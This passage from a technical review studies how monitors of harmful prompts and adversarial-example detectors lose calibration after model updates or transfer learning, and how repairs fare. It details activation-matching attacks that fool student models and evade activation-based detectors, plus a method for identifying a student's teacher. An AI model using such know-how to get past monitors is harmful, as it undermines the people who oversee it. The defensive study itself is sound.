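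Shire and Kim counted an estimate of the change in the false-positive rate as correct if it was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. In the second phase, they recorded their predictions before testing 63 combinations of update and layer. The estimate was correct for 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for a model that ignored changes in spread.

Many of these successes were easy because the false-positive rate hardly changed. In the 22 combinations where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was correct in 77.3% and the version that ignored spread was correct in 40.9%. The gap was larger in the first phase, where 120 combinations had a change of that size. The full model was correct in 85.8% of them and the version that ignored spread in 26.7%.

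The model uses scores collected after the update, including scores for the prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. It can therefore be used to explain a change that has already happened, but not to forecast the effect of the next update.

Post-training has a similar effect on monitors that predict when a vision-language model will make a mistake. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, another anonymous submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim discuss, found that post-training mostly shifted the scores together, which preserved their ranking. The figures above show that, for the monitors of harmful requests, a shift without a change in spread was often not enough.

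### Checking a detector after an update

Shire and Kim used the 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase to compare several checks that an operator could run without collecting new labels. They call a combination damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In an average redraw, about 103 of the combinations were damaged.

The first check uses Duan's cut-offs, which are a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 or a final AUC below 0.70. This check needs labelled prompts, but the operator can reuse old ones.

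The second check uses only stored harmless prompts. The operator runs them through the updated model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores and estimates how much the false-positive rate at the old threshold τ has changed:

G = Q((τ − μ₁) / σ₁) / Q((τ − μ₀) / σ₀)

Here Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3, G is about 12.

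Two alternatives use the same prompts. One counts how many reach the threshold before and after the update. The other is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
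| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC check missed nearly all the damaged combinations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged the most damaged combinations but also raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless updates, because it reacts to any change in the scores, even among scores far below the threshold. The other two checks performed about equally well, and counting is the simpler of the two.

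Counting alarms is still imperfect because few harmless prompts score near a 1% threshold. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each of 1,000 harmless prompts, it will flag ten on average, with a standard deviation of about three. This random variation can make a doubling of the alarm rate look smaller, or make a smaller change look like a doubling.

Comparing activations before and after an update was a poor way to detect a change in the false-positive rate. The activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure at every layer, but the false-positive rate at the monitor's layer tripled after the update.

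Duan reported steady AUCs after quantisation, and Tsatsos did after distillation, but these results do not show that an operator could have kept the old threshold. Shire and Kim note that on the distilled models, Tsatsos's transferred monitors flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful when used at their default threshold.

### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to keep the monitor, run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold. In the nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A fresh set of harmless prompts from the same source worked about as well, giving 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

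Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore the old true-positive rate. After the update to Mistral-7B, the monitor caught 79.1% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, with a false-positive rate of 15%. At the new threshold it caught 35.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% it caught before the update. In most other cases, the monitor with the new threshold caught about as many harmful prompts as the original, or more.

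*The base case* also chose new thresholds using harmless prompts. These thresholds worked only when the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

An operator can choose a new threshold from live traffic without stored prompts, but doesn't know how much of that traffic is harmful. One method sets the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked well while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up most of the alarms the method allows. On one dataset, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and the monitor caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

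Another repair corrects the activations and leaves the threshold unchanged. Shire and Kim's monitor standardises each activation by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation. They recalculated both values on the updated model. With an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, like the monitor's training data, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With 99% harmless traffic, it was 4.7 to 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases.

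This probably happens because standardising moves the average reference prompt to zero. In the training data, zero lay between the harmless and the harmful prompts. If nearly all the reference prompts are harmless, a typical harmless prompt lands at zero, much closer to the threshold than before. Someone who updates the reference activations of an image detector could make the same mistake by using a different mix of classes from the original.

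An alignment map, the repair that Duan used, can also leave the threshold miscalibrated. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map from the new activations to the old ones and kept the monitor and threshold unchanged. They tested each map on the nine first-phase cases, the nine second-phase cases and nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The AUC remained acceptable in every test, but it had also been acceptable without a map. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 of the 27 with a rotation.

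A map has to be very accurate to get a 1% false-positive rate right. A map that shrinks normally distributed scores by 10% towards the mean of the clean inputs lowers the rate from 1% to 0.5% without changing the ranking. Duan judged repairs by their AUC, so an operator who uses his method should still measure the false-positive rate afterwards and probably choose a new threshold.

An attacker who can tamper with the reference inputs or with the update itself can defeat repairs of this kind.

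### When the student's ordinary images are new

Shire and Kim used the same prompts before and after each update, so only the model changed. When an image model is transferred, the images usually change too. A detector that measures distances from the teacher's images may score the student's images as unusual even if every layer the detector uses is frozen.

The experiments of Lee and colleagues on unfamiliar images show how large the effect can be. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, fitted the Mahalanobis detector and set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Then they gave the same network clean photographs of house numbers:

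| Version of the detector | House numbers flagged |
|---|---|
| One layer | 54.5% |
| One layer, with the image shifted slightly towards the nearest class | 92.3% |
| Several layers | 91.5% |
| Several layers, with shifted images | 96.4% |

Lee and colleagues wanted the detector to flag these images, since a network trained on animals and vehicles cannot classify house numbers. But if a developer freezes this network and trains a new head to read house numbers, the activations and the detector's scores stay the same, and every alarm in the table becomes a false alarm. With 10,000 clean photographs a day, the simplest version of the detector would raise about 5,450 false alarms, compared with 500 on the original kind of image. The refinements that made the detector better at flagging house numbers would raise even more.

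The figure for the simplest version is the most informative because the versions with several layers also depend on their layer weights. A detector with weights trained on adversarial examples might flag a different share of the house numbers.

For a linear monitor, a new threshold often fixed the false alarms. It may not be enough for a detector that measures distances. Suppose a detector stores a mean of (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The student's clean images have the same spread but centre on (10, 0), and an attack moves an image by 3 in the second coordinate. These are the squared distances from the stored mean:

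| Image | Teacher's images | Score | Student's images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean image | (0, 0) | 0 | (10, 0) | 100 |
| Clean image one standard deviation to the right | (1, 0) | 1 | (11, 0) | 121 |
| Average clean image after the attack | (0, 3) | 9 | (10, 3) | 109 |

Among the student's images, the second clean image looks more suspicious than the adversarial one. If the points are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.95 on the teacher's images and about 0.62 on the student's.

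The old threshold of 9.21, set for a 1% false-positive rate, flags nearly all of the student's images. A new threshold can bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the detector would then catch only about 3% of adversarial images, compared with 55% on the teacher. Recalculating the mean on the student's clean images restores both rates.

In one study of surveillance video, new data ruined the ranking. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested detectors of unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath, rather than detectors of adversarial examples. Each detector stored a frozen network's activations on normal frames from one dataset, then scored new frames by their distance to the nearest stored activations. Averaged over four networks, the AUC was 0.704 on the dataset used for fitting and 0.499 on the others. Mahalanobis distance did no better in a comparison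 on three of the four datasets, where the AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497.

DINOv2 had the highest average AUC on familiar scenes but also the largest drop, from 0.725 to 0.490. In some pairs of datasets, the AUC was well below 0.5 because normal frames of the new scene looked more unusual than its anomalies.

Detectors did worse when moved from a narrow set of images to a varied one than when moved the other way. A detector fitted to one footpath had an average AUC of 0.384 on a dataset with many campus scenes, while a detector fitted to the campus scenes had 0.589 on the footpath, which is still poor. If this carries over to adversarial examples, a detector would transfer better from a teacher trained on objects of all kinds to a student that classifies only road signs than from a road-sign teacher to a student that classifies all kinds of objects.

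The losses may be smaller for adversarial examples, which can change a network's activations far more than a bicycle in the corner of a frame does. Rashidi's detectors were also weak to begin with.

Small changes in the data do less harm. *USAD* (2026) presents an adversarial-example detector that compares a batch of images with a batch of clean ones, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, its false-alarm rate was below 10%, and it still caught every batch from a common many-step attack.

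### Choosing a threshold with few clean images

A developer who refits a detector on a student should set the threshold on clean images that were not used to fit it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each class and took its threshold from the same images it was fitted on. The detector seemed to withstand an attack that defeated other detectors, but its actual false-positive rate was 77%.

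The covariance matrix causes much of this error because it fits the images used to calculate it more closely than it fits new ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. With 512 normally distributed activations, the average squared distance is 512 for the images used in fitting and about 571 for new images of the same class. A threshold set to flag 5% of the fitting images would be about 562, so the detector would flag more than half of new clean images.

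Holding out images is difficult when there are few of them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of harmfulness monitors in fine-tuned language models, set thresholds on 100 separate harmless prompts with a target false-positive rate of 5%. The rates on other harmless prompts were between 4% and 9%. Errors of this size are expected because only about five of the 100 prompts score above such a threshold. In the same study, choosing a new threshold after fine-tuning improved many monitors but made some worse.

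The smallest face student that Wang and colleagues built had 650 photographs in total. Even if the developer used all of them to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold would depend on the six or seven highest scores, and no photographs would be left to train the new head or refit the detector.

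## Why attacks carry over from teacher to student

An attack made on a teacher can succeed on a student even if the teacher's detector no longer works on that student. The attacker needs only one altered input that the student misclassifies, so a single weakness shared by both networks is enough. The detector, however, has to give suitable scores to nearly all clean inputs, so all of its stored quantities must fit the student.

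An attacker can also tolerate a much higher error rate than a detector can. A detector that wrongly flags 37% of clean images is useless, but if an attack works on 37% of images and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five images has about a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Matching the activations of another image

Wang and colleagues designed their attack for someone who has the public teacher but cannot see the student's weights or training data. The attacker starts with a source image x, such as a photograph of one person, and a target image xₜ, a photograph of the person whom the student should recognise instead. The attacker also picks a layer K that the student's developer probably copied and froze. If T_K(x) stands for the teacher's activations at that layer, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

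minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

The first part brings the activations of the altered image close to those of the target image. In the second part, d measures the visible change to the image and P is the largest change the attacker allows. Wang and colleagues used a measure of structural difference for d because limiting the distance between pixel values left tattoo-like patterns on faces. Altering each image took about two minutes on one GPU.

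This objective does not include the student's classes, head or later layers. If the layers up to K are frozen, the student computes the same activations at layer K as the teacher, and these are the only input to its later layers. If the activations for x′ and xₜ matched exactly at layer K, the student would therefore give both images the same label, however its developer had trained the later layers. In practice, the match is only approximate because the attacker can't change the image much.

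An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, has an easier task. For this kind of attack, Wang and colleagues tried five target images from different classes and kept the one whose activations they could match most closely.

Attacks that imitate activations existed before they were used against student models. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an earlier version by Sabour and colleagues, and *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) covers the same method in face recognition.

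### Success on different kinds of student

Wang and colleagues attacked their four students with 1,000 pairs of source and target images each, assuming that the attacker knew which layers were frozen:

| Student | Frozen layers | Student gives the target's class | Student gives any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
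| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on faces and traffic signs and got almost the same figures.

The attack did worse when more of the student had changed, but the four students also differed in their tasks and in the limit on visible change. The iris student was unusually sensitive to any noise, so the attack's 100% success rate on it is weak evidence of how well the activations matched.

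The attack's success depends heavily on which layer it targets. On the face student, the targeted attack worked at least 88.4% of the time from layer 13 onwards but only 1.2% at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which an attacker can hardly imitate without visibly changing the image. On the traffic-sign student, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Attacks on deeper layers did worse because those layers in the student no longer matched the teacher's.

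Attackers can often work out which teacher a student came from. Wang and colleagues made an image for which a candidate teacher's last copied layer outputs only zeros. If the student is that teacher with only the head replaced, its output is just the new head's bias terms, which are nearly equal. An image made for the wrong teacher produces a much more uneven output. This test identified the right teacher for all seven students they tried.

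Full fine-tuning does not reliably stop the attack, because a student's protection depends on how far its weights move, and training every layer may barely move them. Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for the PyTorch software library to build two students, training only a new head in the first and every layer in the second. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on the first and 87.4% on the second. They suspect that the tutorial's short training at a low learning rate hardly changed the weights.

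Developers with little data may not be able to retrain much of the model. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, a face-recognition student with two more trainable layers was only 19.1% accurate, compared with 97.69% for one with just a new head.

### Why ordinary attacks on the teacher fail

Wu and colleagues also tried three general attacks: the one-step method FGSM, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. The images fooled the teacher almost 100% of the time, but in most cases they fooled the students only about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found the same with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which fooled their four students less than 0.3% of the time.

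The same three attacks succeeded between 90.0% and 99.8% of the time when Wu and colleagues computed them on the students themselves, so robustness in the students does not explain this result.

General attacks fail to carry over because they work from the teacher's final output. They push an image across a boundary between two of the teacher's classes, but the student has a new head with different classes and boundaries. A change that makes the teacher classify a street sign as a traffic light does not necessarily bring the image closer to the student's boundary between two speed limits.

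The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference and how a refitted Mahalanobis detector would score each attack. The layer is frozen, and the student's two classes are again centred on (2, 0) and (−1, 3). The detector stores both means and flags scores of 9.21 or more. Suppose the student's head assigns each image to the nearer centre, while the teacher's head divided its classes where the first number equals 3. The attacker starts from the clean image at (2.3, 0.4), and the target image, from the second class, is at (−1.2, 3.3).

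| Alteration | Activations | Student's answer | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.3, 0.4) | First class | 1.0 |
| General attack made on the teacher | (3.1, 0.4) | First class | 5.5 |
| General attack made on the student | (0.6, 1.7) | Second class | 17.0 |
| Matching attack made on the teacher | (−1.0, 2.9) | Second class | 0.04 |

The general attack on the teacher crosses the teacher's boundary but leaves the student's answer unchanged, so the detector is right not to flag the image. The general attack on the student stops just past the student's boundary, where clean images are rare, and the detector flags it. The matching attack puts the image among clean images of the second class. It fools the student and still gets the lowest score in the table. (Some general attacks continue well past the boundary, so the contrast is not always this sharp.)

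### How shared layers can hide an attack

In the last row of the table, the detector fails because the layers it uses have not changed. Wu and colleagues suggested the opposite cause, the student's modified structure and weights.

Suppose a detector uses only layer K and later layers. Its score is some function s of the activations at layer K, because those determine everything that follows. With a perfect match,

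T_K(x′) = T_K(xₜ), and therefore s(x′) = s(xₜ)

The detector flags the altered image only if it would also flag the clean target image. Its true-positive rate on such attacks therefore equals its false-positive rate on the target images, typically 1% or 5%, and no threshold can make the two rates differ. Refitting the detector doesn't help, because it still receives the same numbers for both images.

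This is an inference from the attack's objective. Wang and colleagues counted how often their images fooled the students but did not report how an activation-based detector scored them.

Two other findings make the inference more plausible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that when Sabour and colleagues turned the activations of their altered images back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that it is easy to construct pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly identical activations in the layer before the output. So a standard network's late activations can be a poor guide to what is in the picture.

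A detector would probably catch some of these attacks. The attack minimises the Euclidean distance between activations, and a nearly perfect match by that measure can still have small errors in the low-variance directions, which a Mahalanobis detector weights most heavily. An attacker who knew about the detector could include the same weighting in the objective.

The argument also doesn't cover layers before K, where the altered image may still resemble the source. A detector that combines early and late layers could therefore notice that the early activations suggest one person and the late ones another. The argument doesn't apply to a detector that scores only the image, because x′ and xₜ are different pictures.

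Freezing layers keeps a detector's stored activations valid, but it also leaves the attacker with an exact copy of those layers. Fine-tuning them makes the attacker's copy less accurate, but the activations then drift, which can make a frozen detector fail.

### Attacks on fine-tuned students

Full fine-tuning seemed to protect the flower student well, but researchers soon found exceptions besides the PyTorch one. In 2019, Rezaei and Liu designed an attack that needs the teacher but no images from the student's classes. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) showed that an attack intended for students with only a new last layer also fooled students fine-tuned from end to end. Networks trained from random weights were much more robust to it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better to a fine-tuned network than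 to one trained independently.

Measurements from 2026 confirm that attacks can survive fine-tuning, though success rates vary widely. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. They trained a network to alter any image so that a public encoder (a backbone without a head) produces the same features for it as for one image chosen in advance. The objective is close to that of Wang and colleagues, but the trained network can alter new images without a separate optimisation for each.

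Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned six encoders together with new heads on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attack still used the original encoders, and it made the students predict the chosen image's class between 84% and 100% of the time, averaged over three datasets used to train the attack. They attribute this to how little the encoder's weights change during fine-tuning.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The encoders were trained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, so fine-tuning did not need to change them much. The fine-tuning test also used six encoders on which the attack had succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on STL-10 with frozen weights, and left out four others, including some on which it had succeeded less often. Even among the six, fine-tuning sometimes weakened the attack. For one encoder and one attack dataset,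 the success rate fell from 98.93% to 70.65%.

Lei and colleagues also plotted the activations of clean and altered images. The clean images formed a separate cluster for each class, but the altered ones did not. This shows that the attack removed the differences between classes, but not whether a detector would have flagged the altered images. An attack that always uses the same target might be easier to detect across many inputs, because the altered images would produce unusually similar activations.

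Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* that other attacks on public encoders also remain effective after developers tune a model for their own task.

Fine-tuning made a clearer difference for models that classify electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG). In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked students of four public encoders without access to the students. They ran 20 labelled recordings per class through the public encoder and calculated the mean features of each class, rescaled by the usual spread within classes. They altered each new recording in a single step to make it less similar to its own class mean and more similar to the others.

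For three general-purpose encoders, this attack lowered the students' balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by 31.78 percentage points when only the head was new and by 14.02 points after full fine-tuning. An attack that moved the features away from their original values without using class information lowered it by only 5.93 points across both kinds of student.

Fine-tuning gave no such protection with the fourth encoder, which was built specifically for recordings of imagined movement. Accuracy fell by 44 to 48 points in students with only a new head and by 49 to 60 points in fully fine-tuned ones. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pre-training preserves more task-relevant structure, which gives the attacker better class means.

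The attack uses much the same statistics as a Mahalanobis detector, class means and the spread around them, but it can tolerate much rougher estimates. In one test, all the reference recordings came from a single person in a different dataset, made with different equipment, and the attack still lowered accuracy by an average of 16.70 points. A detector with reference data that far from the student's ordinary inputs would probably raise many false alarms.

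### When general attacks do transfer

Wu and colleagues measured the 2% on teachers and students with different tasks. General attacks can transfer much better between networks with the same task, because those networks have similar class boundaries.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested this on 60 image classifiers that decide whether a face is real or manipulated. ("Detector" in their title means these classifiers, not something that flags adversarial examples.) They combined six backbones with two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data, attacked every classifier and tried the resulting images on all the others. Then they compared pairs that shared one characteristic with otherwise similar pairs that did not:

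| Shared characteristic | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Same kind of pre-training | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Same training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks, and the Carlini–Wagner variant looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Shared pre-training helped both attacks transfer, which suggests that fine-tuning does not erase weaknesses acquired earlier. This is only indirect evidence about teachers and students, because all 60 classifiers were fine-tuned networks and none of the attacks was tested on a teacher. Also, different backbones with the same pre-training had learned from the same data but could not have the same weights.

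In the same experiment, attacks succeeded far more often when only one of many attempts had to work. On average, images altered using one classifier fooled another 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with the other attack. But an average of 96.37% of images had at least one altered version from the other 59 classifiers that fooled the target. The figure was still 64.48% after excluding source classifiers that had the target's backbone or all of its manipulated training images. These last two figures are upper limits, because a real attacker would have to find out which version works, but they show why a low average success rate is weak evidence of safety.

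Attacks also transfer from a fine-tuned model back to its base, though they succeed less often. *TRAP* (2026) reports an attack on a fine-tuned version of MolmoAct, a robot-control model, that succeeded 48.05% of the time on that version and 18.39% of the time on the pre-trained version.

Attacks may carry over even between models with no known family relationship. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images altered using several public CLIP models that also fool commercial models with unpublished weights. The paper's explanation is that the alterations encode concepts that many models represent similarly, and do not depend on one model's class boundaries.

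### Attacks from another network against a trained detector

A defender who refits a detector to a student usually trains it on attacks made against that student, while an outsider has to make attacks on the teacher or some other network. The detector may therefore receive images unlike those it was trained on, even though its stored activations are up to date.

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, measured a severe version of this mismatch. They protected a VGG16 network with detectors based on LID and Mahalanobis distance, training both on adversarial images made on VGG16. Then they tested them on images made with eight attacks on ResNet18, a network with a different architecture. These are the average AUCs:

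| Dataset | LID | Mahalanobis | Their own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.722 | 0.866 |
| House numbers | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.928 |

If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.742 would catch about 23% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Performance also varied widely between attacks, which can't be seen from the averages. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.991 against the one-step attack, but only 0.702 against a common many-step attack and 0.658 against Carlini and Wagner's.

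The change of network explains much of the weakness. A Mahalanobis detector fitted only on clean images scored 0.859 on CIFAR-10 when the attacks came from VGG16 itself, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on attacks raised this score. The switch to ResNet18 therefore probably lowered the trained detector's score by more than 0.1. The LID result fits the earlier finding by Lu, Chen and Yu that LID performs badly against images made on another network.

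The paper's own detector lost less, with its AUC on CIFAR-10 falling from 0.949 to 0.914. It learns only from clean images, and 32 of its 45 measurements come directly from the pixels, in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. Those 32 do not depend on which network the attacker used. Against DeepFool, however, the detector's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.590.

DeepFool makes very small changes, so many of its images may not have fooled VGG16. The description of the test does not make clear whether Cheng and colleagues removed those images. If they did not, the AUCs are too low.

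The figures do not apply directly to students. A student is usually much closer to its teacher than VGG16 is to ResNet18, so attacks made on the teacher might look more like the ones in the detector's training set. But none of the eight attacks tried to match the activations of a target image, and the detector could do worse against one that did. A developer normally has both models and can check this by making general and activation-matching attacks on the teacher, keeping the images that fool the student, and measuring how many the refitted detector flags.

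## Defences that do not depend on one fixed network

A developer who refits a detector on a student model has to refit it again after the next update. Some defences need less work because they rely on fewer properties of the model.

### What each defence assumes

In adversarial training, the developer adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. Any resulting robustness is in the classifier's weights, which transfer learning may then change. Wu and colleagues say that adversarial training, like detection, is unsuitable for transfer learning because it is not optimised for the particular student. A student with a frozen backbone may keep some of the teacher's robustness, but the developer has to attack the student to find out how much.

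Detectors that use activations also rely on the weights, though some recent ones store less than older methods. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs neither a separate encoder nor a set of reference images. It looks for unusually large changes across a few neighbouring layers, and for outputs that change when the image is altered slightly. What counts as unusual still depends on the network, so a student would need at least a new threshold.

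| Defence | What has to stay the same | What to redo after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weights | Train against attacks on the new model |
| Detector that uses activations | Weights, layer widths and often the class list | Refit the stored quantities and the threshold |
| Activation monitor repaired with a rotation | Layer widths | Fit a new rotation, check the threshold |
| Monitor based on relative representations | How inputs relate to each other inside the model | Run the reference inputs through the new model, check the threshold |
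| Detector that checks the image against its predicted class | Class list | Learn what the new classes look like |
| Detector that alters the image and compares outputs | Stable outputs on clean images | Set a new threshold on clean images |
| Detector that uses only the image | Nothing about the model | Nothing, unless the images change |

The defences near the bottom of the table need the least work, but they use the least information about how the model processes an image internally.

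### Refitting a detector on the student

The best evidence that refitting can work comes from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019), published in the same year as the claim that detection does not suit transfer learning. The researchers built three students from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its top layer and trained the students to recognise eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. The training sets ranged from 18,438 to 75,397 images.

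Three of the four attacks reduced the student models' accuracy to below 1% while changing each pixel by at most one level out of 255.

Ma, Niu and colleagues then fitted detectors to each student, using images that they had kept out of its training. The detectors included kernel density, LID and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the activations of the second-last layer. These are the lowest and highest AUCs over the four attacks:

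| Images | Set aside to fit detectors | Set aside to test them | Kernel density | LID | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 8,515 | 2,129 | 1.000 | 0.942–0.996 | 1.000 |
| Chest | 6,706 | 1,677 | 0.993–1.000 | 0.784–0.969 | 1.000 |
| Skin | 426 | 107 | 1.000 | 0.648–0.959 | 0.987–0.998 |

Kernel density is half of the method that Wu and colleagues cited as their example of a detector that stops working. After refitting, it worked almost perfectly on these student models, so the claim should not be read as meaning that this type of detector cannot work on a student. The experiment did not include a frozen detector, so it does not show how much refitting helped.

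The skin detectors needed only 426 images, which is encouraging for small projects. But those images covered just two classes, and a set of the same size would give a student with 65 classes far fewer images of each.

Attacks on medical images also seem unusually easy to detect. Ma, Niu and colleagues note that the same methods often have AUCs below 0.80 against some of these attacks on ordinary photographs. They found that the students' activations for clean medical images were simple and covered a small area, so an attack's distortions stood out. Attacks may be harder to detect when the student classifies flowers or faces.

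None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector, although Carlini and Wagner had already used such an attack to defeat the density-based method on an unchanged network. Ma, Niu and colleagues themselves suggest that an attack concentrated on the diseased part of an image might fool both the classifier and the detector.

They also trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the others, and the AUC was 1.00 every time. However, they used the same images for training and testing, so the detector had already been trained on every clean image in the test, which makes the result less impressive.

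### Comparing outputs instead of activations

A detector can also treat the classifier as a closed box and check whether small changes to an image alter the answer. A well-known example comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. As *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, the method runs three versions of each image through the classifier: the original x, a copy c(x) with fewer colours and a smoothed copy m(x). If f is the classifier's output, the score is the larger of the two differences:

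s(x) = max(‖f(x) − f(c(x))‖, ‖f(x) − f(m(x))‖)

The formula works for any number of layers and classes, so it runs on a student model without changes. The threshold probably needs resetting, but the developer can do that with clean images, without running any attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the method assumes the classifier gives stable answers for clean images. This may hold for the teacher but not for the student. Smoothing a photograph of a dog leaves it recognisable, but smoothing a small photograph of a speed-limit sign may turn a 3 into an 8, which would change the student's answer even without an attack.

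The results vary a lot. Kim and colleagues' median-filter test, which is of the same kind, worked well or poorly depending on how they had fine-tuned the classifier. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) lists feature squeezing with an AUC of 0.208 against a weak one-step attack and 0.505 against a weak many-step attack. These figures are poor either way, but they may be the shares of attacks caught rather than AUCs, because an AUC of 0.208 would mean that the detector ranked most images backwards.

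Other detectors compare the image with the class the model assigned to it. The detector in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) looks for a mismatch, such as a picture of a cat labelled "dog". It has to learn what each class looks like, so it does not cover new classes, even if every backbone weight stays the same.

It also tends to flag clean images that the classifier gets wrong, since their predicted labels are wrong too. An operator may welcome these alarms, but they can be frequent when the student model is weak.

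### Detectors that use only the image

Moitra and colleagues wanted a detector that would not need retraining when the classifier changes. Theirs is a separate network with three layers and about 5,900 parameters. Its score is the average size of the n numbers z₁, …, zₙ in its last layer, which they call the energy:

E(x) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ|

They train the network one layer at a time so that the energy is close to 0.1 for clean images and much higher for adversarial ones. The target for adversarial images is 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. They then run 200 clean images through the network and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their energies.

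In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the protected classifier was a VGG19 network. The detector learned from attacks on a ResNet18, and the researchers tested it on attacks made on a MobileNet-v2:

| Attack | Reported AUC |
|---|---|
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 0.98 |
| Many-step attack (PGD) | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.79 |
| AutoAttack | 0.79 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works | 0.50 |

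The results were almost the same when the attacks came from the protected VGG19 itself. Changing the classifier therefore makes little difference to this detector, as expected from its design.

The AUCs need some care, because they changed when Moitra and colleagues moved the threshold, and a true AUC cannot do that. They probably calculated them from the detector's final decisions, in which case

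AUC = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a value of 0.79 means the detector caught about 63% of the adversarial images. This fits another of their results, in which all of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on VGG19 fooled the classifier and 39% also got past the detector.

In the experiment most relevant to transfer learning, Moitra and colleagues also changed the images. They trained a detector on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and moved it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They changed only the threshold, using 200 clean images from the new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the detector performed about as well as detectors trained on that dataset.

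Two hundred images are few enough for most student projects, but they give an imprecise threshold, and the actual false-positive rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 8%. All three datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, so the experiment does not show that 200 images would be enough for a move to X-rays.

### What happens when the images change

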